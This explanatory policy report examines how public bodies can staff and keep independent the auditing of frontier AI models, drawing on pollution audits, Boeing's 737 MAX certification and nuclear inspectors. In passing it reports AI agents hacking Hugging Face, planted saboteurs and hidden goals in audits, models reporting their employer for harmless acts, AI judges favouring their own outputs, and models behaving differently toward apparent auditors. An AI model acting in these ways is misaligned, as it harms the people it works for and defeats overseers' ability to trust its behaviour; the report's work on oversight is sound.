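Outside evaluators mostly recruit from the same small field as governments and developers. Critics raised this after METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano. The American institute had hired Christiano as its head of AI safety, and he had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined the board after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. Curi also mentions an Anthropic employee who had just moved to METR.

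Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would normally have to step aside.

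That rule is workable in accountancy because there are so many accountants. If METR, AISI and CAISI excluded everyone with a friend, former colleague or partner at a frontier developer, they might have almost nobody left who could do the work. A more practical rule would require evaluators to publish their ties and keep people with the closest ties off the relevant case.

Large consultancies could eventually widen the field by training people from cybersecurity and statistics, but their involvement so far does not show that they have. Accenture's work for Anthropic, for example, is led by Faculty, a British firm that had earlier placed staff in the department that housed AISI. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role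 on the development team. By that standard, six people from METR can examine only part of what Anthropic does.

Nobody has published a count of where evaluators' staff come from, so the only evidence that they come from a single pool is individual careers. But all six companies must have auditors in place by the same date, four weeks after the White House announced it, so at least some of the companies will probably approach the same few organisations.

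### Accredited auditors and a common fee

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a way to stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit audit firms against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to the clearinghouse, which would fund the auditors and assign them to companies.

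Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that AI audits could be more honest if developers did not choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other technical staff to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

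The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much assignment alone would achieve. Pollution is also easier to audit than alignment, because a second technician can repeat a reading and get roughly the correct answer. Two honest alignment auditors might disagree about the same transcripts, and independent funding would not help the clearinghouse decide which of them was right.

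The clearinghouse would therefore need its own experts to decide whom to accredit. It would need fewer experts than a body that reviewed every model, because it could examine each audit firm every year or two. The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness, because a developer that expected a bad audit could stay out and pay nothing, unless customers or the government refused to deal with companies outside the scheme.

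### Free resources for a British laboratory

Developers are also offering direct support to public laboratories. In October 2026 the British government set aside £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to relevant models. Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, and neither company's contribution includes a cash grant.

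The companies' contribution could thus be worth twice the public money, although credits may cost a developer much less to supply than their face value. Credits and access ease governments' shortages of computing power and model access, but they don't add people who can judge evidence. Anthropic's technical support does provide such people, but they work for Anthropic.

If the lab used its credits to test the donors' models, it would depend on companies whose products it might criticise. Scientists who had built two years of experiments around one company's models would know what they could lose if the credits stopped, even if the company never threatened them. The government could reduce this pressure by having donors commit to each contribution for a fixed term, whatever the lab finds. It left AISI less exposed to this conflict of interest by giving the institute public money in the same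 package.

### AI models as auditors

AI can save reviewers a lot of reading. A person spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 2,100 transcripts from Anthropic's blind audit would need 350 hours. The human researcher needed no more than two hours, because the AI had already picked out the most suspicious transcripts.

That result depended on an expert at the end, since the AI's own summaries missed most of the saboteurs. Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 also favours using AI as an assistant. The AI investigators in Anthropic's hidden-goal game and in *AuditBench* missed many of the planted problems. They can generate leads, but a public body should not clear a model just because an AI found nothing.

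An AI auditor also produces false leads. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to converse with the model under test and another to score the results. When Anthropic ran it on 14 frontier models, some tried to report their employer for harmless acts such as putting sugar in sweets. A person had to decide whether this behaviour was a dangerous habit, a sensible instinct badly applied, or a sign that the scenario was unconvincing.

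Anthropic, which built Petri, named AISI among its early users, so a public body was already studying models with a tool made by one of their developers. Anyone can inspect the tool, which removes much of the risk of relying on it. The model that runs inside it is harder to inspect, and the most capable models for that role come from the companies under review.

Using a developer's model to check that developer creates several problems. The auditing model may share the faults of the model it examines, because the same company trained both on similar data. It may also score that model too highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models tended to score their own summaries above those of other models and people, even where human judges saw no difference. The study tested older models on a simple task, but the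 tendency may persist. The developer can also update or withdraw the auditing model during a review.

A second AI auditor from another company helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that each auditor misses 30 per cent of serious faults. Together they would miss only 9 per cent if their errors were independent, but still 30 per cent if they always missed the same faults.

Using a rival's model to audit a developer raises a confidentiality problem, however, because a reviewer can't send Anthropic's training records to a service that OpenAI runs. An open-weight model on a government computer avoids this problem, and no company can switch it off. The best open models are several months behind closed ones. They are probably good enough to sort transcripts, but a weaker model may miss deception by a stronger one.

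Models may also respond differently to auditors than to other people. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who the user appeared to be (described by Krywko). The effects were small on average, but models answered employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer did. Government testers should therefore vary the identity they present to the model, whether a person or an AI asks the questions.

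### How Boeing staff certified parts of the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on company employees for decades. Its delegation programme lets a manufacturer's engineers check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the rules, while the manufacturer still pays them. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50.

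The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where a single faulty sensor could trigger it. The extended version could move the tail surface by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Faulty sensor readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes.

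An international team of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and so could not independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change to the software, but that key engineers deciding on certification did not.

Lack of expertise was only part of the cause. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A House committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the delegated employees who replied had perceived potential "undue pressure". A larger FAA team might still have missed a change that Boeing hid, but a team that understood flight control software would have been more likely to ask why the new system relied on a single sensor.

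Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act required the FAA to approve each new member of a company's delegated unit and give these employees direct access to FAA staff. It prohibited managers from interfering with these employees' work and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that move the controls without the pilot. The FAA also had to check a company's assumptions about how pilots would react before delegating approval of certain new design features. The Act authorised money to recruit specialists in software and human behaviour.

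These changes did not fully separate the delegated staff from their employer. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the 2020 law reported that Boeing's structure still allowed retaliation against them, for instance through pay. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The law mostly did not address manufacturing faults like this one, and the FAA responded by sending more of its own inspectors to the factory.

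METR's and Apollo's evaluators are more independent than Boeing's delegated engineers, because the developers don't employ them, and governments don't yet let them approve anything. The aviation case is more useful as a warning of what could happen if AISI, CAISI or the AI Office began to treat a clean audit as sufficient. Developers change models much faster than Boeing changed the 737, and a change made between the audit and the release could go unnoticed, as the revised MCAS did.

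### Inspectors who work on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They are government employees with free access to the plant, and specialists in regional offices support them. The NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, to stop inspectors from growing too close to the plant's staff. The agency recovers most of its budget from fees on the industry, but operators don't choose their inspectors.

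The time limit addresses a danger Chiodo sees in embedding evaluators at AI companies. He told Krywko that the evaluators go to Friday drinks with the staff, make friends and find it hard to criticise them. Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, which is an argument for having auditors on site despite this danger.

Inspectors stationed on site can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. NRC inspectors had been at the plant throughout. Congress's spending watchdog found in 2004 that they had seen signs of the leak but hadn't recognised how serious it was, partly because they lacked training in that kind of corrosion.

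Placing two government inspectors at each of the six companies in the accord would take 12 people, the same number as METR and Apollo have agreed to place at Anthropic and OpenAI, and would be affordable. But they would have no settled standard for alignment to check against, whereas a Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspector can compare a plant with its approved design and operating limits, so the job would suit a few experienced researchers better than a large group of new recruits.

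### How small an expert core can be

A public body that contracts out most of its testing still needs experts to specify the work, check it and reach a decision. It needs enough of them to handle the workload and to cover for resignations. The five questions about alignment evidence call for somewhat different skills, and if the only person with one of those skills leaves, nobody on staff can tell whether a contractor has got that part wrong.

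The retention rate among bank regulators who started in 2008 implies an annual staff loss of about 14 per cent. AI researchers have more tempting job offers, so the table also uses a loss of 25 per cent. The table assumes that each person covers one skill, that people leave independently and that the body can't replace them within the year.

| People per skill | Size of core | Chance of losing at least one skill in a year, if 14% leave | If 25% leave |
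|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 53% | 76% |
| 2 | 10 | 9% | 28% |
| 3 | 15 | 1% | 8% |

A core of five is therefore fragile, and ten is a reasonable minimum if most staff stay for several years. The minimum would be lower if some researchers could cover two skills and higher if recusals were common, since two people with the same skill are no help if both own shares in the company under review. Ten people on AISI's top salary would cost about £1.7 million a year with pensions, less than 3 per cent of AISI's annual funding. CAISI would need to assign ten of its 30 staff to this work, and it has no alignment team to start from.

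The core staff also have to repeat some of the contractors' tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat. If a contractor does one test in ten badly, repeating ten tests chosen at random would find at least one bad test 65 per cent of the time, and repeating 22 would find one 90 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the person repeating a test can recognise a bad one, which takes regular practice.

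A public body should probably keep some original testing for its own staff, even where a contractor could do it more cheaply. Reviewers who only manage contracts will lose their working knowledge of how models behave. They may also leave, because hands-on testing is part of what drew them to the job.
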